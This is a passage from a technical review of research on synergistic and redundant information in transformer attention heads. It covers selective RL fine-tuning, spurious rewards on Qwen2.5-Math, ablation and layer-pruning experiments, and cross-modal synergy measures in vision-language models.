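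Later papers have drawn stronger conclusions from the contrast. Riedl and Rosas infer that synergistic representations "require reinforcement-driven optimization to unlock". But Pythia-1B's synergistic core formed during ordinary next-token prediction, so reinforcement learning is not necessary for such a core to form. *Consciousness as Uncommon Self-Knowledge* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that reinforcement learning increases synergistic integration more than supervised training does. The experiment provides no evidence for this, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report accuracy after fine-tuning but no new synergy scores.

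### What Qwen2.5-Math gains from rewards

The choice of model matters because Qwen2.5-Math improves even with rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, which was used in the synergy experiment, also improved with random rewards, but more slowly. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse.

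Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen behaviors that a model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. The 7B model's answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with spurious rewards increased the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

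*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models scored zero on a newer benchmark. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The researchers did not test the 1.5B model for leaked questions, and a smaller model may have memorised fewer of them.

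Part of the apparent gain can also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the question is in the official chat format, and that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to this format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model should at least beat simple prompting before anyone credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning.

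Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent benefit, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The effect also occurs outside Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens and an instruction to solve the maths problem. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The paper's explanation is that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour the starting model can already produce.

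This affects how to interpret the synergistic half's advantage over the redundant half, but doesn't explain it, since both trained on the same problems with the same method. Updating the synergistic heads might make it easier to bring out code, familiar formats or remembered answers, and a higher MATH score would not distinguish these from better reasoning. Repeating the experiment with random rewards would test this directly. If the synergistic half still did better by a similar margin, the advantage could not depend on learning from correct answers. Repeating it with a Llama model and newly written problems would address the leaked questions.

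### Synergy or position in the network

If Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has the usual layer profile, its synergistic half lies mostly in the middle layers and its redundant half mostly near the two ends. The experiment would then compare training the middle of the network with training its ends. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report this model's profile, so it is unknown how closely the two halves match the middle and the ends.

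A head's position could plausibly matter by itself. Changing an early head alters the input to every later layer, and many of the weights in those layers stayed fixed in this experiment. Middle-layer heads that put most of their attention on the first token may have spare capacity, so training could give them new functions without disturbing much else.

Evidence on which layers reinforcement learning changes most is mixed. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used GRPO to teach small models to play tic-tac-toe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the representation changed most clearly around layer 12 of 28. Boards at that layer separated mainly by whose turn it was before training and by how far the game had progressed afterwards. The statistic for game progression rose from 274 to 2,330 at layer 12, but it was only 412 at layer 13 and 1,278 at layer 14, so the exact location of the change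 is uncertain. A change in the residual stream at layer 12 can also come from changes to weights in earlier layers.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that freezing the late layers of vision-language models during reinforcement learning reduced performance substantially, while freezing the early layers did not. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which the middle layers matter and the early and late layers are dispensable. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* found that the changed weights were spread about evenly across the layers, but this does not imply that all the changes matter equally. None of these studies measured synergy.

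*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies particular layers where Qwen2.5 models trained with spurious rewards switch from reasoning to memorised answers. If many synergistic heads are in those layers, training the synergistic half could raise MATH scores by improving recall of memorised answers, rather than by improving generalisation, which is the explanation Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose.

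Researchers could control for depth by dividing the heads within each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One condition would update the six most synergistic heads in every layer, and the other would update the remaining six. Any advantage for the first group could not then be due to depth.

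## Ablation experiments: do synergistic units matter more?

A high synergy score, calculated from recordings, doesn't establish that the model depends on a head. Testing that requires an intervention, so researchers have switched off or corrupted selected heads, experts and whole layers, a procedure called ablation. Both research groups found that damaging the most synergistic units generally does the most harm, but it is much less clear that synergy is the reason.

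### What fragility predicts

The experiments rest on the argument that synergistic information is fragile and redundant information is robust. Riedl and Rosas present this as a general principle, but they also cite an exception from a 2023 paper by Orio, Mediano and Rosas, which describes how noise can strengthen high-order structure in some systems.

The coin-toss examples show what the argument predicts for an ablation. The table gives the number of bits of information about the target that an observer loses when sources are missing.

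| Case | Without X₁ | Without X₂ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing one source affects the copied bit and the exclusive-or differently, but removing both does the same harm in each case. Redundant heads are therefore safe to remove only while other heads still carry the same information. If researchers remove the most redundant heads first, the damage should stay small until the last copies are removed, then rise steeply. If they remove the most synergistic heads first, most of the damage should come early.

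A source can also matter because it carries information no other source has, as in the two-bit copy. The synergy-redundancy rank does not account for this unique information, so an important head can be anywhere in the ranking.

Noise has a similar effect to removal. If each source bit has a 10% chance of being flipped, the two sources still provide 0.74 bits about the target in the copied-bit case, but only 0.32 bits in the exclusive-or case.

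For attention heads, the scores cover only a pair's own next activity, so the prediction also assumes that the model uses the pair's joint information to produce its output.

### Changes in the model's predictions

In their first experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite and attention heads in three other models. They removed these units either from most to least synergistic or in random order, with five random orders per model.

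They measured the effect as behaviour divergence. The intact model first writes a reply to a prompt. Both versions of the model then read that reply, and at each token the researchers compare the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next token x:

divergence at token t = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Here p(x) is the probability from the intact model and q(x) the probability from the damaged one. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The behaviour divergence for a prompt is this value averaged over all the tokens of the reply. Both models receive the same text, so an early mistake by the damaged model cannot affect its later input.

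In all four models, removing units in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them at random. The results appear as curves, with no values in the text. Each model's two curves must meet once every unit is removed, so the evidence is the gap between them before that point.

Behaviour divergence measures how much a model's output probabilities change, not whether its output gets worse. Suppose the intact model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, and the damaged model reverses them. The divergence is 2.5 bits, although the sentence may be just as good. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is only 0.12 bits, but the most likely answer has changed from "yes" to "no". Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose the measure because many of their prompts, such as requests for a story, have no single correct answer.

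This experiment has no condition that removes the most redundant units first, so the result does not show that redundant units are dispensable. Removing units from either end of the ranking might be worse than removing them at random. This is plausible because redundant heads are concentrated near the input and output, and deleting the first layer does so much damage that researchers who study layer removal often leave that layer out.

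### Loss of accuracy

Two other experiments include a redundant condition and measure correct answers.

| | Noise experiment | Removal experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| Units | Attention heads or experts | Attention heads |
| Damage | Gaussian noise added to the units' weights | Weights set to zero |
| Amount | 25% of units | Increasing number of heads |
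| Excluded layers | None mentioned | First and last |
| Test | MATH | GSM8K |
| Most harmful | Synergistic units | Synergistic heads first |
| Least harmful | Redundant units | Redundant heads first |

In the noise experiment, the researchers corrupted two sets of weights for each attention head. One set helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the other converts the head's output into a contribution to the residual stream. They corrupted all the weights in each expert. They do not state how strong the noise was.

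Zhang and colleagues instead removed heads one after another, ordered by the difference between their persistent synergy and persistent redundancy. In Gemma 3 12B, their main example, removing the most synergistic heads first reduced accuracy fastest, removing heads at random had a moderate effect, and removing the most redundant heads first had the weakest effect. They repeated the experiment in three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In their summary, removing synergistic heads first is consistently more harmful than removing redundant heads first, but only "typically" more harmful than random removal.

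The removal experiment is more informative because it shows how damage accumulates as heads are removed in each order. But it leaves out the first and last layers, which may make redundant heads look safer to remove than they are. Leaving those layers out makes sense for studying the interior of the network, since they deal directly with input and output tokens. It also keeps many heads that score as redundant but are likely to be essential from being removed. The noise experiment doesn't exclude these layers, and adding noise to redundant units still did the least harm, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole result.

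The two experiments come from separate groups and use different benchmarks, kinds of damage and versions of the score, so together they are good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter for mathematical problems. Riedl and Rosas also write that synergistic information "collapses sharply" under perturbation, but this is an inference from behaviour, because neither group computed synergy scores after the damage.

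### Removing whole layers

Zhang and colleagues also intervened on whole layers, including their MLPs, and measured the effect on later layers. They compared what a later layer adds to the residual stream before and after the intervention:

disturbance = length of the change in the layer's addition / length of its normal addition

If a layer normally adds (3, 4), with length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the intervention, the change is (0, 3) and the disturbance is 0.6.

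They used four interventions:

- **Full ablation** skips a source layer while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the answer.
- **Prompt-only ablation** skips the source layer only while the model reads the prompt, so any later effect comes from information stored at that stage.
- **Direct subtraction** removes the source layer's contribution from the input of one later layer and recomputes only that layer.
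- **Subtraction at later positions** does the same but counts the effect only on tokens generated after a chosen point.

Interior layers tended to cause the largest disturbances in all five models. The sensitive region was narrow in Qwen3-4B, broader in Qwen3-14B and more variable in Gemma. Direct subtraction is the most specific test because it isolates what one layer receives from another, whereas in a full ablation the change passes through every layer between the source and the affected layer.

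These results support the importance of interior layers but provide little evidence about synergy, because the interventions do not distinguish synergistic heads from other heads in the same layer. Removing a layer that adds a longer vector to the residual stream also tends to cause more disturbance, and the measure does not correct for that vector's length. A disturbance inside the network also does not necessarily change the model's answer.

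### Depth, output size and steady activity

The head experiments, like the selective fine-tuning, do not separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the heads is 256, the same number as in eight layers. If most of the top quarter is in the middle layers, damaging those heads is close to damaging a block of middle layers.

Random removal does not control for how the removed heads are distributed across layers. Removing a random quarter of the heads takes out about eight of the 32 in each layer, usually between five and eleven, so every layer keeps most of its heads. Removal by synergy can take out almost all the heads in some layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that their comparisons involve the same number of parameters, but this does not make the damage equally concentrated.

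Concentration alone probably doesn't explain the result, because removing the most redundant heads first also concentrates the damage, and Zhang and colleagues found that this was less harmful than random removal. The location of the damage remains a possible explanation.

Researchers could test this by shuffling the scores among the heads within each layer and repeating the removal. Each layer would lose as many heads at each stage as in the original experiment, but those heads would be chosen at random. If the shuffled order did as much damage, the scores would predict harm no better than the layer alone. The Llama result is some evidence that they predict it better, because the model's synergistic and redundant heads alternate across the intermediate layers and the ranking still predicted harm. However, Llama's outer layers could still account for much of the difference.

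A fair test would compare heads of similar average activity, because output size can affect the result. When random noise is added to the weights that convert a head's output, the error in the residual stream is proportional to the length of that output. The same amount of noise in the weights therefore causes a larger error for heads with longer outputs. The synergy score does not depend on average length, so this would make synergistic heads seem more important only if they happened to have longer outputs.

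The magnitude of the residual stream also matters. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2025) discusses evidence that activations in many models become more variable with depth, so that the deepest layers change the stream very little relative to its size. Removing late heads could then have little effect simply because their contributions are small compared with what is already in the stream.

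The score depends only on how a head's activity fluctuates from token to token, but setting the head to zero also removes its average output, which later layers learned to work with during training. Replacing each head's output with its average would remove only the fluctuations.

Another useful comparison is with an established measure of importance. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, use one that Michel, Levy and Neubig introduced in 2019. It multiplies a head's output by a number g, which normally equals 1, and calculates how quickly the model's error on the correct answer changes as g moves away from 1:

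importance = | change in error / change in g |, at g = 1

This measure needs no information decomposition. If it predicted ablation damage as well as the synergy rank does, synergy would be an unnecessarily complicated way to find important heads. The synergy rank would add something new if it still predicted damage among heads with equal scores on this measure.

The control most specific to the synergy score is to rank heads by how steady their activity is, since two slowly changing heads can score high without interacting. Steady heads might also be important, for example because they track the subject of a sentence. The ablations would then correctly show that high-ranking heads matter, but the ranking would reflect steadiness rather than synergy. Neither group reports any of these controls.

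### Pruning by a different network measure

A study by Huang and colleagues of pruning, which removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller, shows how much of a network measure's success can come from depth. They recorded the activity of attention heads on 400 reasoning questions and measured how similarly each pair's activity varied across questions. They linked the most similar quarter of the pairs and used software to divide the network into communities of closely connected heads.

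They then gave every head a core score, which is the share of its connection weight that lies within its own community, and a bridge score, which is higher when its connections spread evenly over several communities. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89.3% of the most important quarter of heads had low bridge scores, compared with 36.9% of the rest. High core scores were also more common in the most important quarter, at 49.4% against 23.8%.

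This does not necessarily contradict the fragility argument, although important heads share most of their variation with a group of similar heads, which sounds more like redundancy than synergy. Similarity between heads across questions differs from persistent redundancy between tokens, so a head could have close neighbours in Huang and colleagues' network and still rank as synergistic. They did not calculate either ΦID score.

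To test their scores, they pruned individual weights in six models, keeping more of the weights in layers and heads with high core and low bridge scores. They measured the result mainly as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Using the scores gave lower perplexity than the competing methods, by up to 20%. The figures for Qwen3-8B, after removing 70% of weights with a method called Wanda, show where the benefit comes from:

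| How pruning varies across the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Same share from every layer | 71.1 |
| By head scores only | 97.6 |
| By layer scores only | 58.3 |
| By layer and head scores | 52.6 |
| More from later layers, by a fixed progression | 57.3 |

Pruning by head scores alone did worse than uniform pruning. Pruning by layer scores alone did much better, but it only came close to the method in the last row, which varies pruning by depth without measuring connections between heads. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the head scores because they affect only attention weights, while the layer scores also affect the MLPs. Combining the two scores still worked best, so the head scores do help once the right layers have been chosen.

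Most of the synergy rank's predictive power may likewise come from differences between layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest compressing models by preserving their most synergistic components. A test of this should compare it with a simple rule based on depth, as well as with random pruning.

### Whether the middle layers are dispensable

Other work on pruning seems to contradict the idea of an essential core. ShortGPT deletes the layers whose output most resembles their input. According to Wang and colleagues, it keeps up to 85% of a model's accuracy after deleting 20–30% of the layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite *Transformer Layers as Painters*, by Sun and colleagues, for the view that middle layers represent information in a shared way, so a model can do without some of them. They also cite Lawson and Aitchison, who showed that models can learn to skip middle layers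 entirely.

The contradiction is smaller than it first appears. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence for dispensable layers concerns the deeper ones. Those layers may lie beyond the synergistic peak. A model that learns to skip its middle layers can also learn to do their computation in other layers during training, so this is a different test from deleting layers of a trained model.

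Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue more generally that the middle layers seemed redundant in pruning studies only because those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. Riedl and Rosas repeat the argument and predict that these layers become indispensable when a task requires combining several factors.

#### Easy benchmarks hide damage

The newest pruning studies strongly support the first half of this reply. Wang and colleagues used ShortGPT to delete layers from Qwen3-8B. Accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but fell almost to zero on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, once a tenth of the layers were gone. In one test, the collapse began with the first deleted layer. In another, which varied how long the model could reason, performance held up fairly well with one layer missing and collapsed after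 two or three were deleted.

Shrestha and colleagues found a similar gap after trying to repair the damage. They deleted a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers written by the intact ones. Llama 3.1 8B recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write an answer. Even when they trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems, accuracy on that benchmark stayed well below its original level:

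| Model | Intact | After deletion | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The gap appears on multiple-choice tests as well as in long written answers. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) reports that several pruning methods lose more accuracy on the reasoning-focused items in a set of such tests. Its own method, which accounts for dependencies between layers, loses less. One would expect such dependencies if some layers back each other up, since each could then be removed alone but not together.

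#### Integration or accumulated error

Harder tasks might reveal damage simply because they take more steps. If a damaged model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a one-step task 99% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This would happen wherever the damage was, even if synergy played no role.

Shrestha and colleagues ran a test that largely avoids the problem. They gave models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up over a long text. Deleting single layers near the middle of Llama substantially reduced its accuracy on 200 such problems. This kind of arithmetic requires integration. Finding the last digit of the sum of two random digits, for example, is a base-ten version of exclusive-or, because knowing only one of the two digits gives no information about the result. The Llama result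 fits the reply well.

The other models fit this pattern less well. In Qwen2.5 7B, deleting deeper layers made arithmetic errors frequent, and deleting layer 23 of 28 sharply increased mismatched brackets in code. Both tasks require the model to combine information, yet the sensitive layers are closer to the output than a central core would be.

Wang and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 7B, and tested each resulting model on AIME24. Almost every layer contributed, and they concluded that reasoning is spread widely over the network. They also found that models with deleted layers often produce repetitive text. With ShortGPT pruning, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers containing long repeated passages rose from 10% to 40% after one layer was deleted and to 100% after two. Further training almost eliminated the repetition but did not restore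 the lost accuracy.

The reply therefore explains why a model can lose layers and still do well on easy tests, but the pruning results do not show that integration happens specifically in the middle layers. They measure the effect of removing whole layers, so synergistic heads could still matter more than neighbouring heads.

The ablation experiments on synergistic heads do not settle this either, because their accuracy tests used only mathematics. To support the reply, researchers would have to show that removing the same heads hurts performance much more on a task that needs integration than on one of similar length that does not.

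Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues may already have the data for a first check. They list their six prompt categories in order of increasing complexity, so they could compare behaviour divergence between categories. If the reply is right, the gap in divergence between removing synergistic units and removing random ones should be small for grammar correction and grow with task complexity.

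## Other measures of synergy in transformers

The layer profile and the ablation rankings both use persistent synergy, which concerns the information a pair of units carries about its own next state. In 2026, other researchers measured synergy in transformers with different sources and targets. If the middle layers integrate information in some general sense, these measures should peak there too. The results so far range from little synergy at any depth to a maximum at the last layer.

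### Synergy between an image and a question

A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors and processes them together with the tokens of a question. The image and the question are therefore natural sources, and the answer is a natural target. Answering "What colour is the car?" is an example of synergy, since neither the photograph nor the question gives the answer by itself.

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, which have 32 layers each. In every layer, they averaged the image token vectors and, separately, the question token vectors, then used PID to split the information that the two averages carry about the answer. They used six kinds of question about photographs, with at least 900 examples of each, all of which the models answered correctly.

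Information unique to the image vectors is usually highest in the first two layers and falls with depth. Information unique to the question vectors dips around layer 13, rises steeply from about layer 19 and makes up about 82% of the total in the final layer. Synergy stays under 15% of the total in every layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the question vectors early and then reasons within those vectors, with little joint use of the two sources.

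Their tables do not support the abstract's claim that synergy is below 2%. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits at the last layer, or 5.7%, and ranges from 2.5% to 11% between kinds of question. Their appendix defines redundancy by MMI, under which the less informative source never has unique information, yet the tables list unique information for both sources. Applying MMI to the same totals raises synergy by the amount listed as unique to vision, to an average of 12% and a maximum of 28%, for questions about categories.

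The totals are also hard to take literally. A discrete answer can carry 22 bits only if it has more than four million possible values. The appendix instead describes the target as the model's score for the correct answer, which has no such limit. In that case, however, 22 bits would mean that the vectors predict the score almost perfectly. Wu and colleagues advise caution about absolute values and rely on the shapes of the curves.

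They also tested their explanation by preventing question tokens from attending to image tokens in all layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that this would leave more information unique to the image vectors and increase both the synergy and the total. The table gives the changes at the last layer.

| Kind of question | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% |
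| Logical selection | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% |
| Location | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% |
| Comparing attributes | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% |
| Choosing an attribute | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% |
| Choosing a category | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% |

All three predictions hold for only two of the six kinds. Information unique to the question vectors also rose by 7.7% for spatial relations, although those vectors could no longer receive much information from the photograph. If that information were translated visual evidence, it should have fallen.

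#### A larger survey with a different answer

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about the same model. They examined 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The sources are the average image vector and the average text vector at the model's input, and the target is the option the model chooses. To find what each source contributes alone, they replaced the other with noise.

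Their redundancy rule comes from a 2014 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues. Among all joint distributions in which each source keeps its actual relationship with the target, it uses the one in which the two sources together carry the least information about the target. Any information the real pair carries beyond that minimum is synergy. In the exclusive-or example, neither coin is related to the target, so three unrelated coins qualify. There the sources carry 0 bits about the target, so the real pair's 1 bit is all synergy. In the two-bit copy, the target fixes both sources, so no other distribution qualifies and synergy is zero, which is the common-sense answer that MMI doesn't give.

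Xiu and colleagues converted each layer's vector into a prediction as if that layer were the last. The conversion worked in four models. Synergy typically emerges and peaks in the middle-to-late layers, often weakens near the output, then jumps at the final layer. This jump is the opposite of the inverted U, in which synergy falls towards the output.

The low values in early layers are partly due to the method. When a prediction gives the listed options too little probability, Xiu and colleagues replace it with equal probabilities for every option. If that happens for every question, the predictions carry no information and synergy is zero, even if the layer combines image and text in a form the output stage cannot yet decode.

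| | Wu and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Image and question vectors in the current layer | Image and text vectors at the input |
| Target | The answer, or the model's score for it | The option the model prefers, read from the current layer |
| Estimator | Transformation to a bell curve, then Gaussian formulas | Neural network |
| Redundancy rule | MMI, according to the appendix | Bertschinger and colleagues |
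| Synergy in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Small at every depth | A hump in the later layers and a jump at the last |

The choice of sources can explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that by layer 20 the model has encoded the car's color, red, in the question vectors. Those vectors can then predict the answer on their own, so Wu and colleagues count the information as unique to language. Xiu and colleagues still count it as synergy, because at the input the answer required both the photograph and the question.

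This does not explain why Wu and colleagues also find little synergy in the earliest layers. Before the first layer runs, the question vectors contain nothing from the image, so the two sets of sources are nearly the same. The low synergy may come from their Gaussian formulas, which can miss relationships like exclusive-or, and a question that selects which part of an image matters works in much the same way.

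Xiu and colleagues also compared synergy with performance, which nobody has done for persistent synergy across models. On two benchmarks, the models with more synergy were more accurate (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74) and lost more accuracy without the image. The link was weaker on two others that depend more on background knowledge. In the work of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, the attention heads of Gemma 3 4B showed the clearest pattern of synergistic middle layers. Yet Xiu and colleagues measured only 0.17 bits of cross-modal synergy in that model on the general benchmark, compared with 1.11 bits in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two findings are compatible because the synergy-redundancy rank only compares heads within a model. A clear layer profile evidently does not imply that a model combines its inputs strongly.

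*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors that models make about images, uses "synergy" more loosely. The researchers masked the image, the text or both and measured how much each attention head's output changed. They call a head a "synergy head" if it draws on both sources in fairly balanced amounts, so a head that only adds the two together would qualify. They state that their synergy score is not a true measure of synergy. Their more useful result here is that heads change category from one generated token to the next, which scores averaged over a whole reply cannot show.

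### Dividends for groups of heads

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses the Harsanyi dividend, a measure from cooperative game theory. If two workers earn 3 and 4 alone but 10 together, the pair has a dividend of 3. For a group of three, the dividend is the group's value minus the dividends of its individual members and pairs.

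For attention heads, Bouchaffra used entropy as the value and reversed the sign. A head's "symbol" for a question is the sequence of tokens to which it attends most. With H for the entropy of these symbols, the dividends are

pair dividend = H₁ + H₂ − H₁₂

triple dividend = H₁₂ + H₁₃ + H₂₃ − H₁ − H₂ − H₃ − H₁₂₃

The pair dividend is the mutual information between two heads, so it cannot be negative. The triple dividend can be negative, which indicates redundancy, or positive, which indicates synergy. For example, three copies of a fair coin give 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 bit, while two independent fair coins and their exclusive-or give 6 − 3 − 2 = +1 bit. The triple dividend equals the O-information of the three heads with its sign reversed. The measure has no separate target and describes only how the heads' symbols relate to one another.

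Bouchaffra recorded symbols for 500 GSM8K questions and found that every triple he computed was negative. He examined only the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. If the result were sound, it would be notable, since Liardi and colleagues found synergy in most random three-variable systems.

However, using only 500 questions is enough to produce this result. An entropy estimated from 500 examples cannot exceed ln 500, about 6.215. A head reaches this ceiling when every question gives it a different symbol, which is likely when the symbol is a long sequence. Any pair that includes such a head also has an estimated joint entropy of 6.215, so two such heads appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated. Nearly all of BERT's pair dividends are about 6.215.

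The GPT-2 figure fits the same explanation. The dividend for heads 0, 1 and 2 is −5.403. If heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling and head 1 has an entropy of 5.403, the formula gives

3 × 6.215 − (6.215 + 5.403 + 6.215) − 6.215 = −5.403

The negative triples are therefore weak evidence of redundancy. The layer profile already predicts redundancy in the first layer, so even a reliable finding of it there would not test the profile. Testing the profile would require measuring whether triples in the middle layers are positive.

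Bouchaffra scored the importance of heads in all 22 layers of TinyLlama by adding each head's own entropy to half its pair dividends. This score rises when heads share more information with each other, so it is closer to a measure of redundancy than of synergy. The highest scores are in layers 8 to 16, which only resembles a synergistic core.

### Switching groups of heads on and off

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) measured synergy by intervention in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task was indirect object identification. For example, the model should continue "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". They measured performance as the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated name.

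Earlier research had identified heads with different roles in this task. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both help detect that "Tom" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads use that signal to keep later heads from attending to "Tom", and name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads, which included previous-token heads as well as these four types. They ran the model with each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten switched on, replacing the output of each switched-off head with its average on other sentences.

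For a pair of heads, the interaction is

interaction = gain from both − gain from one − gain from the other

where each gain is the improvement from switching heads on. The other eight heads can be on or off in 256 combinations, and the interaction can differ between them. A pair's synergy score is its largest positive interaction in any combination, and its redundancy score is the size of its most negative one.

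| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token with S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name movers with each other | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| S-inhibition heads with each other | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token with induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

An interaction of 0.383 multiplies the odds of the correct name over the repeated one by about 1.5. The pattern makes sense for heads that work in sequence, because an induction head's signal is of little use without an S-inhibition head to act on it. Duplicate-token and induction heads provide similar signals, so either can replace the other. Aghilar and colleagues predicted that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant. They report that this held, but the synergy score is higher than the redundancy score for both groups in the table. Taking the maximum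 over 256 combinations also favours large scores, since a single unusual combination is enough to produce one.

Some heads raise performance much more in combination with others than alone. Name mover 10.0 (layer 10, head 0) lowers performance by 0.24 when it is the only one of the ten heads switched on, but raises it by 0.78 in its best combination. Name mover 9.9 and previous-token head 4.11 have almost no effect alone but raise performance by up to 0.53 and 0.44 in combination. A name mover would be expected to do poorly when tested alone, because it depends on signals from the other heads. The more common kind of ablation, which removes one head from the intact model, might still detect its contribution.

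Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, which allows a rough comparison with the layer profile. The heads' synergy scores average 0.72 in layers 0 to 4, 1.60 in layers 5 to 8 and 0.81 in layers 9 to 11. Of the other measures, this one comes closest to an inverted U, but the researchers chose the heads for their roles in one task. Six of the twelve late heads are backups, which mainly matter when other heads fail, and they average only 0.39. The other six average 1.22, so much of the late decline comes from the choice of heads.

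Even studies that use interventions can label the same result in opposite ways. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares the joint effect of removing attention heads and selected MLP neurons to the sum of their separate effects. In AlphaMed-8B, a medical model, the joint effect was 1.8 smaller than the sum, which the paper calls redundancy. But the joint effect is also smaller than the sum for an exclusive-or, and larger for a copied bit. If "effect" means lost performance, this measure is the interaction of Aghilar and colleagues with the sign reversed, and the AlphaMed result would count as synergy under their definition. The paper describes the result as a single measurement without replication.

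### Three quantities with one name

These studies measure at least three different things. Persistent synergy is synergy about a pair's own next state. The vision-language studies measure synergy about an answer, which is the closest of the three to what Riedl and Rosas require for a claim of emergence. The interventions measure how the effect of one component depends on another component.

Four hypothetical pairs of heads show how much these can differ. In every row except the last, each head's activity is a new fair coin toss at every token.

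| Pair of heads | Persistent synergy | Synergy about the answer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: one head passes a bit to the other, which passes it to the output | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| Backup: both heads send the same bit, and the output needs only one | 0 | 0 | Negative |
| Exclusive-or: the answer depends on whether two unrelated bits match | 0 | 1 bit | Positive |
| Two slow, unrelated heads that the output ignores | 1.47 bits under MMI | 0 | 0 |

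Only an intervention can distinguish the relay from the backup, because in a recording of either one, the two heads carry the same bit about the answer. The strong interaction between induction and S-inhibition heads could therefore come from a relay, in which case PID would classify the shared signal as redundant. The figure in the last row is for a lag-one correlation of 0.8.

Results from different measures can therefore differ without contradicting each other. Cross-modal synergy can be small in a layer whose heads have high persistent synergy, and a redundant first layer in GPT-2 is not evidence about the middle layers of Llama. Two measures may also peak at similar depths but detect different properties.

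A direct comparison would be feasible in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 10,296 pairs. Researchers could score every pair in all three ways:

1. Record the heads' activity over long passages and compute persistent synergy, with time-shifted series as a control.
2. Record the heads' outputs at the last token of many indirect-object prompts and compute the pair's synergy about which name the model chooses.
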